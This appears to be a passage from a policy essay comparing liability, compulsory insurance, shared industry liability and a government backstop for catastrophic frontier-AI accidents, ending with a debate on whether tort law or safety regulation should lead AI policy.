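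Even if the annual premium were 10% of the cover, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026. The leading developers could therefore afford it, but it would cover only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar loss. Trout argues that beyond some level of damage, a higher limit would hardly change how careful the insurer and its customers are. His argument is plausible for accidents that the same precautions would prevent, but less so for a danger that appears only in much more capable models.

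A mutual with five members would not spread risk very far either, since a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. The members would also be rivals, with good reason to inspect one another and equally good reason to keep their research secret.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability" (2025) would make frontier developers responsible for damages that one of them could not pay. Suppose five developers can each pay $200 billion, and one causes $600 billion of harm. It pays $200 billion, and each of the others pays $100 billion. Unlike reactor owners under the Price-Anderson Act, who share the cost of a large accident equally, the company responsible pays all it can before its rivals pay anything. Its incentive to be careful therefore stays as strong as it was, and the others gain a reason to watch it.

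However, they would need some power to stop it. Without that power, a careful developer could lose $100 billion through a rival's mistake that it could not prevent. The total available would still be only $1 trillion, and it would shrink if an accident made customers and investors abandon the whole industry.

### Should taxpayers cover the largest losses?

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop, as it did for nuclear power. It cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from insurers, brokers, AI developers and other organisations, which suggests that private insurance pay for roughly the first $500 million of a loss. A pool funded by the industry would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would cover the rest. If the pool held $25 billion and an accident cost $100 billion, taxpayers would pay $74.5 billion.

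CSIS would first build a national database of AI incidents, because without one the government would not know what it was promising to pay for. It also wants the law to define in advance which accidents qualify, to avoid years of litigation like that between Merck and its insurers over NotPetya. The insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. If they are right, CSIS says, the backstop would cost nothing because nobody would use it.

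Even if the government never has to pay, its promise to do so can make a company less careful. Weil objects to the nuclear model for this reason. He accepts that it may suit reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe and can require companies to do so. He argues that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst accidents themselves.

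His objection applies mainly to a backstop that limits what developers owe. The government could instead pay the victims and then recover as much as possible from the developer, even if that bankrupted the company. Victims would still get their money, and the developer's owners would have as much to lose as they do now.

The table shows which gaps each proposal would close.

| Proposal | Insolvency | Uninsurability | Finality |
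|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | Partly, by charging for the risk early | No | Yes, if a payable accident comes first |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Up to the cover or capital a developer can find | No, but it blocks the release of models without enough cover | Only by blocking releases |
| Trout's mandate | Up to about $2 billion | Up to about $2 billion | No |
| Friedman's shared liability | Up to what the industry can pay | Partly, by using rivals' money | No |
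| CSIS's backstop | For victims, but not for the company's incentives | Yes, with public money | No |
| Safety rules before harm | Makes it matter less | Makes it matter less | Yes, if the rules work |

### Should tort law be at the centre of AI policy?

The main argument for safety rules is that they don't depend on anybody being able to pay for the harm. A regulator can order a test or stop a release before any harm happens. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) ask what tort law can do before and after governments set up such rules. As Weil describes their position, tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They argue that tort law handles very large harms badly, changes slowly and may not deter developers who underestimate the danger.

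Weil instead thinks liability should be the main policy, with rules filling the gaps. Regulators know less than developers do about how these systems work, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules are good at making companies adopt known precautions, but a company that has to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to discover new ones. He answers the complaint that liability is slow by asking legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance, and the complaint that developers are overconfident by proposing compulsory insurance.

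Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how much liability can do. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Detailed rules seemed premature to him because nobody understood the risks well and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, with independent experts checking that they did.

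He also thinks liability can make a company in trouble more dangerous. A developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for may take large risks to earn the money before the court rules against it, because it has nothing left to lose. For an AI developer, the most tempting gamble might be to build a more powerful system faster than its rivals.

Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer than they first seem. Weil admits that his insurance requirement is partly a regulation, because an official has to decide how much cover a model needs before anyone can release it. He would also accept additional safety rules as long as victims could still sue. Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence suits and make them easier to bring. They disagree mostly about who should judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Weil trusts an insurer with its own money at risk more than he trusts an official.

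That preference makes sense for losses an insurer could pay. For extinction, the insurer would never have to pay a claim, so only the punitive damages for smaller accidents would put its money at risk. If no smaller accident is likely, the insurer has no more financial reason to refuse cover than the developer has to stop. Some authority would then have to decide whether the developer may proceed, without relying on anyone's fear of paying. This is a strong reason to give safety rules the larger role for existential losses. Liability could still be the main control on accidents that a company can pay for.

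Neither approach easily reaches a developer in another country. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's court judgments against AI companies, but he accepts that it may not be feasible. Tort law and most regulation would also become much weaker if a government took over its country's AI developers.
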